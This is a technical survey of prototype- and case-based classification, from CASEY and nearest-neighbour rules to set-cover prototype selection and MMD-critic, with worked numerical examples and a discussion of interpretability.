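# Prototype and case-based classification, from prototype selection to neural networks

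## Cases, prototypes and nearest neighbours

Prototype and case-based methods in machine learning classify an item by comparing it with examples whose class is known. The comparison also serves as the explanation for the classification. These methods range from a 1950s rule that stores every example to neural networks that compare a photograph with stored pieces of other photographs.

CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart disease that Phyllis Koton developed at MIT in the late 1980s, is an early example. Kolodner (1992), in *An Introduction to Case-Based Reasoning*, describes how it handled a patient named Newman. CASEY retrieved the record of an earlier patient, David, who had many of the same symptoms. Unlike David, Newman had calcified heart valves and fainted on exertion, so CASEY altered David's diagnosis to fit. It counted the calcified aortic valve as further evidence of aortic valve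 disease and the fainting as further evidence of limited cardiac output, and it added mitral valve disease. A physician who doubted the result could read David's record and judge how similar the two patients were.

### The case-based reasoning cycle

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by retrieving similar solved problems and reusing their solutions. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe it as a cycle of four steps. First, the program retrieves the stored case or cases most like the new one. It then reuses the old solution, either copying it or adapting it to the differences, as CASEY did with David's diagnosis. In the revision step, a teacher, a simulation or the real world tests the proposed solution, which is repaired if it fails. (The results of a medical treatment may take months to appear.) Finally, the program retains the solved case for future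 use. Kolodner describes a similar cycle, with separate steps for adapting, justifying and criticising a rough first solution.

The first step is important because it selects the old case that will serve as the precedent. Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of another he treated two weeks earlier, and they specify that the reminder comes from important symptoms and not from hair colour. A program needs a similarity measure to make this distinction, and the choice of measure determines which case it selects.

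Classification uses only part of the cycle. PROTOS, a program by Ray Bareiss and Bruce Porter for diagnosing hearing disorders, gives a new patient the diagnosis of the best-matching case on file. In one run, its first guess was hearing loss from age, but the most typical case of that class matched the patient poorly. A stored link, labelled with a notch at 4 kHz in the hearing test, led from that case to one of hearing loss from age and noise together. The new patient had the notch and matched the second case well, so PROTOS copied that case's diagnosis.

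Aamodt and Plaza called copying the class of a retrieved case "a trivial type of reuse", and they did not consider a list of feature values with a class attached a typical case. By their standard, most prototype classifiers are more limited than CASEY. They retrieve an example and copy its class, but they omit revision and retention, since the stored examples usually stay fixed after training. Their classifications are still explained in the same way, by the new item's resemblance to a stored example.

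### Prototypes and exemplars in psychology

Psychologists in the 1960s and 1970s argued over whether people who learn a category remember a summary of it or the individual examples. In her 1978 chapter *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch used "prototypes" for the clearest cases of a category, as measured by people's judgements of how good an example each member is. People judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin, for instance. They agree on such judgements even for categories whose boundaries they dispute, and they are faster to confirm that a member belongs to a category when it is typical. Typical members also share more attributes with the rest of their category and fewer with rival categories. Readers often took Rosch to mean that people store a typical member in memory, and she objected. She called talk of "the" prototype "a convenient grammatical fiction" and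 said that her findings limited the possible theories of mental storage but were not themselves such a theory. The claim about storage now called prototype theory is closer to Michael Posner and Steven Keele's 1968 proposal that people form an impression of a category's central tendency and judge new items against it.

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, defended the rival view, exemplar theory, which holds that people store individual examples and that a new item calls up the ones that resemble it. In a simple version of their rule, each item has four features with the values 0 or 1, and every mismatch between two items multiplies their similarity by a number s between 0 and 1. (The full theory allows a different s for each feature.) The support for a category is the summed similarity to its stored examples, divided by the summed similarity to all stored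 examples. For example, suppose category A holds the items 1110 and 1010, B holds 0001 and 1100, and the new item is 1101. With s = 0.5, the new item's similarities to A's items are 0.25 and 0.125, and those to B's are 0.25 and 0.5. B therefore has 0.75 out of 1.125, and the theory predicts that people will answer B two times in three.

Because mismatches multiply, one very similar example counts for more than two moderately similar ones. If each mismatch halves the similarity, an item with one mismatch to the first stored example and three to the second scores 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, while an item with two mismatches to each scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A theory that adds up matching features gives both items the same score. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, Medin and Schaffer found that their theory fitted people's answers better than the additive theories did. Later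 critics objected that experiments in this tradition favoured exemplar memory because they typically used hard-to-distinguish categories with only about four items each. Designers of classifiers face much the same choice between storing the examples and storing a summary of them.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

The simplest classifier, the nearest-neighbour rule, stores all the training examples with their classes. It measures the distance from a new case to each example and gives the case the class of the closest one. If each case is a list of numbers, the usual distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. A common variant chooses the class by a vote among the k closest examples.

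Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges analysed the nearest-neighbour rule in unpublished reports of 1951 and 1952. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved a bound on its error relative to that of the best possible classifier, which uses the exact probability of each class for every case. Even this classifier sometimes errs, because two patients with identical measurements can have different diseases. If its error rate is B and there are two classes, the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule approaches a value between B and 2B(1 − B) as the number of stored examples grows without limit.

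With enough examples, the nearest neighbour of a case is very close to it, so the two have nearly the same class probabilities. If the rarer class has probability r at that point, the ideal classifier picks the more common class and is wrong with probability r. The nearest-neighbour rule is wrong when the case and its neighbour belong to different classes, which happens with probability r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r, or 2r(1 − r). Over all cases, the average of r is B, the ideal classifier's error rate, and the average of r² is at least B², so the nearest-neighbour rule's error rate is at most 2B(1 − B). If the ideal classifier is wrong on 5 per cent of cases, the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong on at most 9.5 per cent.

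This result is remarkable for a rule with no training, but it holds only in the limit, as the number of examples grows without bound. The bound does not give the number of examples that a particular problem needs. Cover and Hart's proof also placed conditions on the distribution of the data; Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave two further proofs of the inequality. With few examples and many features, the nearest stored case may be far away. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, point out that this also weakens the explanation, since a distant neighbour may have little relevance to the case it is supposed to explain.

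### Shrinking the set of stored cases

García, Derrac and colleagues (2012), in *Prototype Selection for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, list heavy storage, slow answers and low tolerance of noise as drawbacks of storing every example. The plain method computes the distance from each new case to every stored example, so with a million examples of a thousand numbers each, a single classification takes a billion subtractions. Efficient search structures reduce that number, but they don't stop a mislabelled example from passing its wrong class to every new case that lands nearest to it. A person also can't read a million cases to find out what the classifier treats as typical.

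Hart's condensed nearest neighbour, from 1968, reduces the number of training examples that must be stored. It starts the store with one example, then classifies each of the others in turn by its nearest neighbour in the store, adding an example only if the answer is wrong. It repeats this until a full pass adds nothing. Suppose the examples lie on a line, at 1, 2 and 3 for class A and at 7, 8 and 9 for class B, and the algorithm takes them in that order. The store begins with 1. The algorithm classifies 2 and 3 correctly but labels 7 as A, so it adds 7 to the store. It then classifies 8 and 9 correctly, and the second pass adds nothing, leaving only 1 and 7 in the store.

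Two stored examples now classify all six correctly, but they can classify new cases differently from the full set. A new case at 4.5 is closest to 3 among the original six, which makes it A, but closest to 7 among the stored two, which makes it B. The stored set depends on the order of the examples and may not be the smallest that works. Finding the smallest is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large data set. The algorithm also keeps the examples it misclassified, so the store tends to fill with borderline and mislabelled cases. This is a worse problem for anyone who wants an explanation, because those cases are atypical.

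The k-medoids method selects typical examples directly. The user fixes a number k, and the algorithm looks for k examples, called medoids, that minimize the total distance from every example to its nearest medoid. A standard procedure starts with any k examples and swaps a medoid for another example whenever the swap lowers the total. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 with k = 1, the medoid is 3, at a total distance of 21. The mean, 6, is not one of the five values. To get a classifier, one can run k-medoids within each class and then apply the nearest-prototype rule, which gives a new case the class of its closest prototype. Because each run ignores the other classes, a medoid can end up right beside another class's examples.

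Learning vector quantization, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the 1980s, takes the other classes into account, and its prototypes need not be examples. Each prototype is a vector w with a class label. For each training example x, the algorithm finds the nearest prototype. If the classes match, it moves the prototype towards the example, to w + α(x − w), where α is a small step size. If they differ, it moves the prototype away, to w − α(x − w).

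Suppose a class A prototype is at (2, 3), a class B prototype is at (6, 6), and a training example is at (4, 2). The A prototype is nearer, at a distance of 2.24 against 4.47, and x − w is (2, −1). If the example belongs to A and α is 0.1, the prototype moves to (2.2, 2.9) and the distance falls to 2.01. If the example belongs to B, the A prototype moves away to (1.8, 3.1) and the distance grows to 2.46. In the basic version the B prototype does not move, and the example is still misclassified after this step. Over many such steps, as α shrinks, the prototypes move to positions where the nearest-prototype rule makes fewer mistakes.

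The point (2.2, 2.9) is not a real patient's record, though. Choosing real examples is called prototype selection, and making new points is called prototype generation. *A Taxonomy and Experimental Study on Prototype Generation for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (Triguero, Derrac and colleagues, 2012) is a companion survey covering the second approach. Generation helps accuracy because a new point can be placed wherever it lowers the error, but it makes the prototypes less useful as explanations. A selected prototype is a real patient whose history a doctor can look up. An average of ten patients can be 40 per cent pregnant, which no real patient can be, and a freely placed vector may not correspond to anything that could exist. Set-cover selection, which picks examples whose neighbourhoods cover the data, uses real examples, as does the Bayesian Case Model, which picks one to represent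 each cluster. ProtoPNet, a neural network for images, learns free vectors and then replaces each with the features of the closest training patch.

### Neural networks and latent space

Distances between raw measurements work tolerably well for tables of medical data but badly for photographs. Shifting a picture of a sparrow by ten pixels changes a large share of the pixel values, even though the bird is the same. A neural network computes other numbers from the picture, and the distance can be measured between those instead.

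A neural network is a function built in layers. The first layer holds the input as a list of numbers. Each unit in the next layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative results into zero. Later layers do the same with the results of the layer before. In a classifier, the last layer gives a probability for each class. The layers in between are hidden layers, and *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) calls their outputs latent features. A hidden layer with 512 units turns every photograph into 512 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space called the latent space.

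Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the training loss, which measures how bad the network's predictions are, averaged over the n training examples: L(θ) = (1/n) Σ l(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ), where θ stands for all the weights, xᵢ for an input and yᵢ for its correct class. In classification, l is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61. The training algorithm repeatedly computes the direction in which each weight must change to lower the loss, then changes all the weights slightly. Designers can add further terms to the loss, such as a penalty for any prototype that lies far from all the training examples.

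The meaning of the 512 numbers depends on the data, the network's design and the loss, and nobody chooses it directly. Inputs of the same class tend to end up close together because this makes them easier for the last layer to classify. The nearest-neighbour rule also works in a latent space. Poché and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and colleagues with suggesting Euclidean distance between the outputs of a trained network's last hidden layer, which measures similarity as the network represents it. Distance between raw inputs reflects the data and reveals little about the network.

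### Post hoc and built-in explanation

Suppose a network predicts house prices from size, location and number of rooms, and a buyer wants to know why the predicted price of one house is so high. Keane and Kenny survey systems that answer such questions by pairing the network with a case-based "twin" trained on the same data. The twin runs a nearest-neighbour search, weighting each feature by its importance as estimated from the network, and displays the most similar houses with their prices. A Korean group tested several ways of getting these weights from 1999 onwards. One was to set a feature to zero in each training example and average how much the prediction changed.

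The similar houses are a post hoc explanation because a separate method produces them after training, and the predicted price would be the same without them. A nearest-neighbour classifier does not need a twin, because the case it presents as an explanation is the one whose class it copied. This is a built-in explanation, which consists of quantities that the model uses to reach its prediction. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what the model computed. Keane and Kenny acknowledge that a twin's faithfulness depends on how well the extracted weights reflect the network.

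Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, based a general case against post hoc explanation on this gap. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that a perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so the original model would be unnecessary. An explanation that differs from the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong on the other tenth, and a defendant or patient cannot know whether she is in that tenth. Even where the two agree, they may use different features. Rudin concluded that people should build interpretable models from the outset for high-stakes decisions such as bail or medical treatment.

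The argument applies most strongly to explanations that claim to show how a model works. Keane and Kenny distinguish these from explanations that offer evidence that an answer is good. Comparable houses with comparable prices are evidence of the second kind, however the network reached its answer.

The main objection to Rudin's conclusion is that following it would reduce accuracy. If an opaque network finds more tumours than a readable model does, insisting on the readable model harms patients. Rudin replied that the difference in accuracy is often negligible for tables of meaningful features, and that where many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. This reply is strong for tables but more speculative for images, because having many good models does not guarantee that one of them is readable or that there is a way to find it.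 Rudin's evidence for images included ProtoPNet, so her reply depends partly on how well such networks perform.

Building the comparison into the model also doesn't ensure that a person will understand it. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A viewer may think the model matched them by colour when it matched them by shape.

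## Selecting prototypes by covering the training data

In *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, Bien and Tibshirani (2011) wanted to help specialists get a sense of a large data set from a short list of examples. Statisticians had mostly made classifiers easier to interpret by cutting the number of variables. With images of handwritten digits, each stored as 256 pixel values, this means finding the few pixels that best tell the digits apart. Bien and Tibshirani instead kept all the pixels and cut the number of images, which they called "sparsity in the samples". Each prototype is a whole training example. The prototypes also classify new cases by the nearest-prototype rule, but Bien and Tibshirani reported error rates mainly to show that the selection was reasonable.

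### The objective

The method draws a ball of the same radius ε around every training example, and each ball covers the examples less than ε from its centre. There should be few prototypes, and the balls around a class's prototypes should cover as many examples of that class and as few examples of other classes as possible. These goals conflict wherever classes overlap, because a ball that reaches the last few examples of one class may also cover examples of another.

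Bien and Tibshirani expressed the trade-off as an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let αⱼₗ be 1 if example j is a prototype for class l, and 0 otherwise. Let sᵢ be the number of chosen balls of example i's own class that cover it, and dᵢ the number of chosen balls of other classes that cover it. (Both are sums of the α's.) The program is:

minimize Σᵢ ξᵢ + Σᵢ ηᵢ + λ Σⱼ Σₗ αⱼₗ

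subject to sᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and dᵢ ≤ ηᵢ for every example i, with ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ηᵢ ≥ 0.

Without the slack variables ξᵢ and ηᵢ, the constraints would require every example to have a prototype of its own class nearby and none of any other class, which is often impossible. The slack variables allow violations but penalize them. The variable ξᵢ is 1 if no prototype of its own class covers example i, and ηᵢ counts the wrong-class prototypes that cover it. The constant λ is the penalty for each prototype. Bien and Tibshirani usually set it to 1/n for n training examples, which is so small that it only breaks ties between sets that do equally well on coverage. They suggested choosing the radius ε by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that gives the fewest errors on held-out parts of the training data.

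### One covering problem per class

The program splits into a separate problem for each class. In the best solution ηᵢ equals dᵢ, since a larger value would only increase the objective. The sum of the ηᵢ therefore counts every pair of a chosen ball and a wrong-class example inside it. These pairs can be counted ball by ball, so choosing potential prototype j for class l adds a penalty Cₗ(j), equal to λ plus the number of examples of other classes in its ball. This penalty is known in advance and does not depend on the other choices. The objective is then a sum over classes, and each class contributes the penalties of its own prototypes plus the number of its own examples left uncovered.

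Each of these problems is a version of set cover. Ordinary set cover is the task of finding the fewest sets in a given collection that together contain every item. The prize-collecting version gives each set a weight and lets the solver leave an item out for a penalty, which is 1 here.

Set cover is NP-hard and, like the search for the smallest condensed set, has no known fast exact algorithm. Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, proved that for any δ above zero, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a cover within (1 − δ) ln n times the smallest possible size, where n is the number of items to cover. For 1,000 items, ln n is about 6.9. This is a worst-case result, and a particular data set may be much easier.

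Bien and Tibshirani therefore offered two approximate methods. One lets each αⱼₗ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve, and then uses these values as probabilities for picking prototypes at random. Its objective value stays within a factor of 2 log m of the best possible for a class of m examples, but they found it slow and memory-intensive on large data sets. They preferred a greedy algorithm, which adds one prototype at a time and so also ranks the prototypes. It differs from the textbook greedy algorithm for set cover, which picks the set with the lowest weight per newly covered item, but they justified it by saying that in their experience it did about as well.

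### The greedy algorithm on eight points

The algorithm starts with no prototypes. At each step it computes a gain for every possible addition:

gain = (examples of the class that the ball newly covers) − (examples of other classes in the ball) − λ

It adds the prototype with the largest gain and stops when no gain is positive.

Suppose eight examples lie on a line, at 1, 2, 3 and 5 for class A and at 6, 7, 8 and 11 for class B. Let ε be 1.5 and λ be 1/8, or 0.125. The table follows the gain of each example as a prototype for its own class. (The program also allows an example to stand for the other class, but here that never gives a positive gain.)

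| Example | Ball covers | Gain at start | After adding 2 | After adding 7 | After adding 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | 1, 2 | 1.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 2 (A) | 1, 2, 3 | 2.875 | added | | |
| 3 (A) | 2, 3 | 1.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 5 (A) | 5, 6 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 6 (B) | 5, 6, 7 | 0.875 | 0.875 | −1.125 | −1.125 |
| 7 (B) | 6, 7, 8 | 2.875 | 2.875 | added | |
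| 8 (B) | 7, 8 | 1.875 | 1.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 11 (B) | 11 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | added |

At the start, 2 and 7 tie for the largest gain. The algorithm can take either first, because adding a prototype for one class never changes the gains for the other. Once 2 is in the set, 1 and 3 would cover nothing new, so their gains fall below zero. The same happens to 6 and 8 after the algorithm adds 7. The isolated example at 11 is still uncovered, so the algorithm adds it as a prototype to cover itself, with a gain of 0.875. The algorithm never adds the example at 5, because its ball would cover one A and one B. The total cost falls from 8, with everything uncovered, to 1.375, which is one uncovered example plus three prototypes at 0.125 each.

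With λ = 2, the algorithm would stop after selecting 2 and 7. Changing the radius ε has a larger effect. At ε = 1 each ball covers only its own centre, so the algorithm keeps all eight examples and the classifier becomes the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule. At ε = 20 each ball covers four examples of each class, so every gain is negative and the algorithm selects nothing.

### Typical cases and borderline cases

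The three prototypes misclassify one of the eight examples, the A at 5, which is closer to the B prototype at 7 than to the A prototype at 2. Condensed nearest neighbour, taking the same examples in order, stores 1, 5 and 6 and classifies all eight correctly. Two of its three prototypes, 5 and 6, are the pair at the border, whereas set cover picks the middle of each cluster and the outlier at 11.

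Eckert, Ceyhan and Schenck (2025), in *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis*, describe the idea behind condensation as the "boundary-proximity principle" that examples near the border between classes contribute most to classification. They attribute it to all prototype methods, but Bien and Tibshirani's objective discourages prototypes near the border, because it penalizes a ball for every wrong-class example inside it. Avoiding the border is better for showing what a class looks like but worse for showing how the classifier treats difficult cases, because the method leaves those cases uncovered.

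An earlier method, the class cover catch digraph, also selects balls greedily but gives each ball its own radius. *Classification of Imbalanced Data with a Geometric Digraph Family* (Manukyan and Ceyhan, 2019) describes a strict version, in which a ball grows until just before it reaches the nearest example of another class, and a relaxed version that tolerates some wrong-class examples. On the eight points, the strict version needs only one ball per class. The B example at 11 is far enough from class A for its ball to stretch back to 6, so this outlier becomes the only prototype of its class. Bien and Tibshirani chose a fixed radius to avoid this kind of result, since one large ball can hide a lot of variation within a class. But Manukyan and Ceyhan found that classifiers built from these variable-radius balls perform well when one class greatly outnumbers the other, because the radii preserve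 information about the examples that the method discards.

### Handwritten digits

Bien and Tibshirani's main test used digits from US postal envelopes, with 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images. Their lowest test error was 2.49 per cent, with 3,372 prototypes, against 3.09 per cent for the nearest-neighbour rule with every training image, a difference of 12 test images. This probably overstates the method's advantage a little, because they

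acknowledged choosing the best result from a range of radii by looking at the test error. They noted that Trevor Hastie and Patrice Simard had reported 2.6 per cent for the nearest-neighbour rule on the same data, which would cut the difference to about two images. People do not do much better. *Human Performance on the USPS Database* (2007) cites two earlier experiments in which human readers made errors on 2.5 and 1.51 per cent of the test images.

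Because every ball has the same radius, a class with more varied members needs more prototypes. The algorithm kept 7 of the 1,005 images of the digit 1, but 101 of the 645 sevens and 661 of the 731 twos. With k-medoids, the user would have had to set these numbers. The first prototype the algorithm chose was a 1 whose ball covered 986 ones and four images of other digits. Bien and Tibshirani's preprint, *Classification by Set Cover* (2009), shows those four images, and all of them look very much like ones.

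A set of 3,372 images is too large for anyone to look through, though. After the first 458 prototypes, each of the remaining 2,914 covered nothing new except itself. With λ at 1/n, any uncovered image with no other digits in its ball has a gain of almost 1, so the algorithm adds it, which it would not do with λ above 1. Test error kept falling as λ fell, so the extra images did improve the classifier, but they did so by bringing it back close to the nearest-neighbour rule.

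Setting λ to 6 stops the algorithm after 88 prototypes, few enough to print on one page. Bien and Tibshirani reported in the preprint that 276 test images were misclassified with these 88 prototypes but classified correctly with all 3,372. The full set misclassifies 50 test images, so the 88 prototypes misclassify between 276 and 326, or roughly 14 to 16 per cent. A larger radius would probably suit a short list better, so using so few prototypes may add fewer errors than this.

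How much the list's length matters depends on its use. The program can explain its classification of one envelope by showing only the nearest prototype, so having 3,371 others doesn't matter. A summary of how people write digits has to be short, but a list short enough for a person to read is a much worse classifier than the one that produced the 2.49 per cent.

This choice is not always necessary on smaller problems. On a heart disease data set with 180 training patients, four prototypes gave a test error of 13.3 per cent, while storing all the patients gave 21.1 or 23.3 per cent, depending on the distance measure. The test set had only about 90 patients, so these rates correspond to 12 errors against 19 or 21. But on wine samples, four prototypes had an error of 11.9 per cent, against 3.4 per cent for the full set, and on a set of vowel sounds the method kept all 352 training examples.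 A user who needs a list of a given length can also fix the length first. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2007 formulation by Carrizosa and colleagues that looks for the set of that length with the fewest classification errors.

### Choosing the distance by hand

The method uses the examples only through the distances between them, and the user has to supply the distance measure. The digit results above depend on a measure that researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories designed for handwriting. Simard, Le Cun and Denker, in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, give an example in which Euclidean distance between pixel values puts a 9 closer to a 4 than to another 9 written at a different angle and thickness.

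Their alternative, tangent distance, allows for seven changes that leave a digit the same: horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, scaling, two kinds of shearing or squeezing, and a change of line thickness. As an image rotates, it moves along a curve in the space of pixel values. Tangent distance replaces this curve with the straight line that is tangent to it at the original image. With all seven changes, the line becomes a flat surface. The distance between two images is the shortest distance between their surfaces, which is quick to compute. The flat surface is accurate only for small changes, which is useful because a slightly tilted 6 should still count as a 6 but an upside-down one should not.

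With the nearest-neighbour rule, tangent distance reduced the error on the postal test images by 3.3 points, from 5.9 to 2.6 per cent, whereas Bien and Tibshirani's prototype selection lowered it by only 0.6 points. Line thickness alone accounted for the last 0.7 points of the tangent-distance reduction, and Simard and colleagues pointed out that line thickness would mean nothing in speech or face recognition.

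Some data, such as the strings of amino acids that make up proteins, have no coordinates. *Mismatch string kernels for discriminative protein classification* (Leslie, Eskin and colleagues, 2004) measures the similarity of two proteins by the short strings they share, allowing a few mismatches. With three-letter strings and one mismatch allowed, AVL in one protein and AVK in another add to the similarity. After scaling, the similarity K is 1 for a protein compared with itself and 0 for two proteins with nothing in common, and the distance between two proteins is √(2 − 2K).

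Bien and Tibshirani used this distance on 1,708 proteins, 45 of which belonged to the family they wanted to detect. The cross-validation error was 1.76 per cent, the same as for a support vector machine, a standard classifier that gives no comparable list of typical cases. This error is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "not in the family" would be wrong on only 2.6 per cent of the proteins. The method also kept more than half of the proteins as prototypes, 26 from the family and 907 from outside it, so it did not produce a short list here either.

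The choice of distance can matter a great deal even for ordinary tabular data. When Bien and Tibshirani switched from Euclidean distance to the sum of absolute differences, the error fell from 21.1 to 13.3 per cent on the heart data but rose from 36.6 to 47.9 per cent on a data set of glass fragments. An analyst can use cross-validation to choose between such distances, but has to propose the candidates first.

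The distance also determines what the explanation means. A reader who sees a thin, upright 7 given as the reason for classifying a thick, slanted 7 needs to know that thickness and small rotations barely affect the distance. For digits, a short list of transformations covers most of the differences that should be ignored. Such a list is much harder to write for photographs of birds, which differ in pose, lighting and background, and neural prototype classifiers learn their distances from data instead.

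## Prototypes and criticisms chosen by matching distributions

Someone who sees only typical examples from a data set may conclude that everything in it looks like them. To prevent this, *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) proposed also showing atypical examples, called criticisms, which the chosen prototypes represent badly. The paper's algorithm, MMD-critic, picks both from the data, so each prototype and each criticism is a whole example. Unlike set cover, it can work without class labels. The aim is a set of prototypes distributed like the whole data set. If a tenth of the photographs in a data set show puppies, roughly a tenth of the prototypes should too.

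### Kernels and maximum mean discrepancy

MMD-critic measures the similarity of two examples with a kernel, k(x, y). A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for two identical examples and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. Unlike the balls in set cover, the kernel has no cutoff distance. The constant γ controls how quickly it falls.

A kernel must equal the inner product of two feature vectors, φ(x) and φ(y), although nobody has to compute these vectors. (An inner product multiplies corresponding entries and adds up the results.) Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the distance between the average feature vector of one set of points and the average feature vector of another. For n data points x and m prototypes z, its square is:

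MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity within the data, the second is twice the average similarity between data and prototypes, and the third is the average similarity within the prototypes.

The kernel determines which differences between the two sets affect the MMD. If φ(x) were x, MMD would compare only the means, so prototypes at 4 and 6 would match data at 0 and 10 perfectly. A Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, and it makes the MMD between two distributions zero only if they are identical.

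### Relevance minus redundancy

The first term of MMD² does not depend on the prototypes. Kim and colleagues dropped it and reversed the sign of the rest, which gives a score to maximize over sets S of at most m examples:

J(S) = (2/(n|S|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ∈S k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1/|S|²) Σᵢ∈S Σⱼ∈S k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Jitkrittum (2017), in a talk with the same title as the paper, labelled the two parts relevance, which is high when the prototypes resemble many data points, and redundancy, which is high when they resemble each other. The user chooses m, and the algorithm selects prototypes greedily by this score.

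Suppose five examples lie on a line at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9. With γ = 0.693, the Gaussian kernel gives a similarity of 0.5 at a distance of 1, about 0.06 at a distance of 2 and practically 0 beyond that. The kernel matrix holds the similarity of every pair:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 1.62 |
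| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 1 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

A single prototype always has a redundancy of 1, so the algorithm starts with the example that has the largest row sum, which is 2. Adding 3 next gives the highest relevance, (2/10)(2.00 + 1.62) = 0.724. But 3 is similar to 2, so the redundancy is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75 and the score is −0.026. Adding 5 instead gives a relevance of 0.612 and a redundancy of 0.5, for a score of 0.112. The scores for 9 and 1 are 0.100 and −0.038, so the algorithm adds 5.

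### Criticisms and the witness function

MMD has a second, equivalent definition. Take any smooth function of limited size, and subtract its average over the prototypes from its average over the data. MMD is the largest difference that any such function can produce. The function that produces it is called the witness function, and apart from a scaling factor it is:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/|S|) Σⱼ∈S k(x, xⱼ)

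The value f(x) is the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. It is positive when examples like x are more common in the data than among the prototypes, and negative when they are less common. MMD-critic picks as criticisms the remaining examples with the largest absolute values of f.

With 2 and 5 as prototypes, f is 1.00/5 − 0 = 0.20 at 9, but 0.06 at 1 and 0.04 at 3, so 9 becomes the first criticism. If the user had asked for three prototypes, 9 would have been the third. Whether an example counts as typical or atypical depends partly on how many prototypes the user wants. Taking the absolute value of f also hides its sign, so the reader can't tell whether a criticism is an example that the prototypes miss or one beside a prototype that makes a rare kind of example look common.

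If the witness function f were the only criterion, near-identical photographs of the same dog in the same costume could fill the list. Kim and colleagues therefore added a diversity term, log det K_C, where K_C is the kernel matrix of the chosen criticisms. For two criticisms under a Gaussian kernel, the determinant is 1 − k², where k is their similarity, so the term is 0 when k is 0 and −1.66 when k is 0.9. Since f lies between −1 and 1 with this kernel, the second of two examples with a similarity of 0.9 scores lower than any candidate that is unlike the first. The diversity term can thus matter more than the witness function, and Jitkrittum asked what would happen without it.

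In the published reviews, one reviewer for NIPS (2016) objected that the second half of the method looked like outlier detection but that the experiments did not compare it with any outlier detector. The objection is fair. A criticism, unlike an ordinary outlier, is atypical relative to a particular set of prototypes, but any reasonable outlier detector would also have flagged the example at 9.

### The guarantee for the greedy search

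There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 prototypes from 1,000 examples, so checking them all is impractical. For some scores, George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that the greedy algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value. This guarantee holds if the score is 0 for the empty set, never falls when the set grows, and is submodular, which means that adding an example to a small set gains at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one.

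Kim and colleagues proved that J has these properties if the kernel matrix meets certain conditions, which Szabó (2017) lists in full in another talk on the paper. All similarities must be non-negative, and every example must have the same positive similarity k* to itself. Each example's similarities to all the others must add up to less than k*, and each similarity between two different examples must be at most k*/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3).

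The last condition is very strict. For the five examples above, the limit is 1/162, but the matrix has entries of 0.5. For the 7,291 postal digits from the set-cover experiments, the limit would be about one part in 388 billion. Szabó points out that a Gaussian kernel satisfies the conditions for any set of distinct points if γ is large enough. But every example then resembles only itself, the row sums are almost equal, and the choice of prototypes becomes nearly arbitrary. The guarantee will usually not cover a kernel that is useful for summarizing data, though the greedy algorithm may still work well with it.

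Even under these conditions, the first prototype is an exception. When different examples have almost no similarity, a single prototype gives a J of about 2/n − 1, which is below the empty set's score of 0 if the data set has more than two examples. Further prototypes raise the score with diminishing returns, so the 63 per cent applies to the improvement over the first prototype and not to J itself.

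### Digits, dogs and a pilot study

Kim and colleagues tested the prototypes as a nearest-prototype classifier on the postal digits, with Bien and Tibshirani's method and k-medoids as baselines. MMD-critic's error rates were similar or somewhat lower. Its advantage was clearest for the first few prototypes, which is useful when a summary must be short. A version that used the class labels, by setting the similarity of digits from different classes to zero, did slightly worse than the version without labels. This experiment did not test the criticisms.

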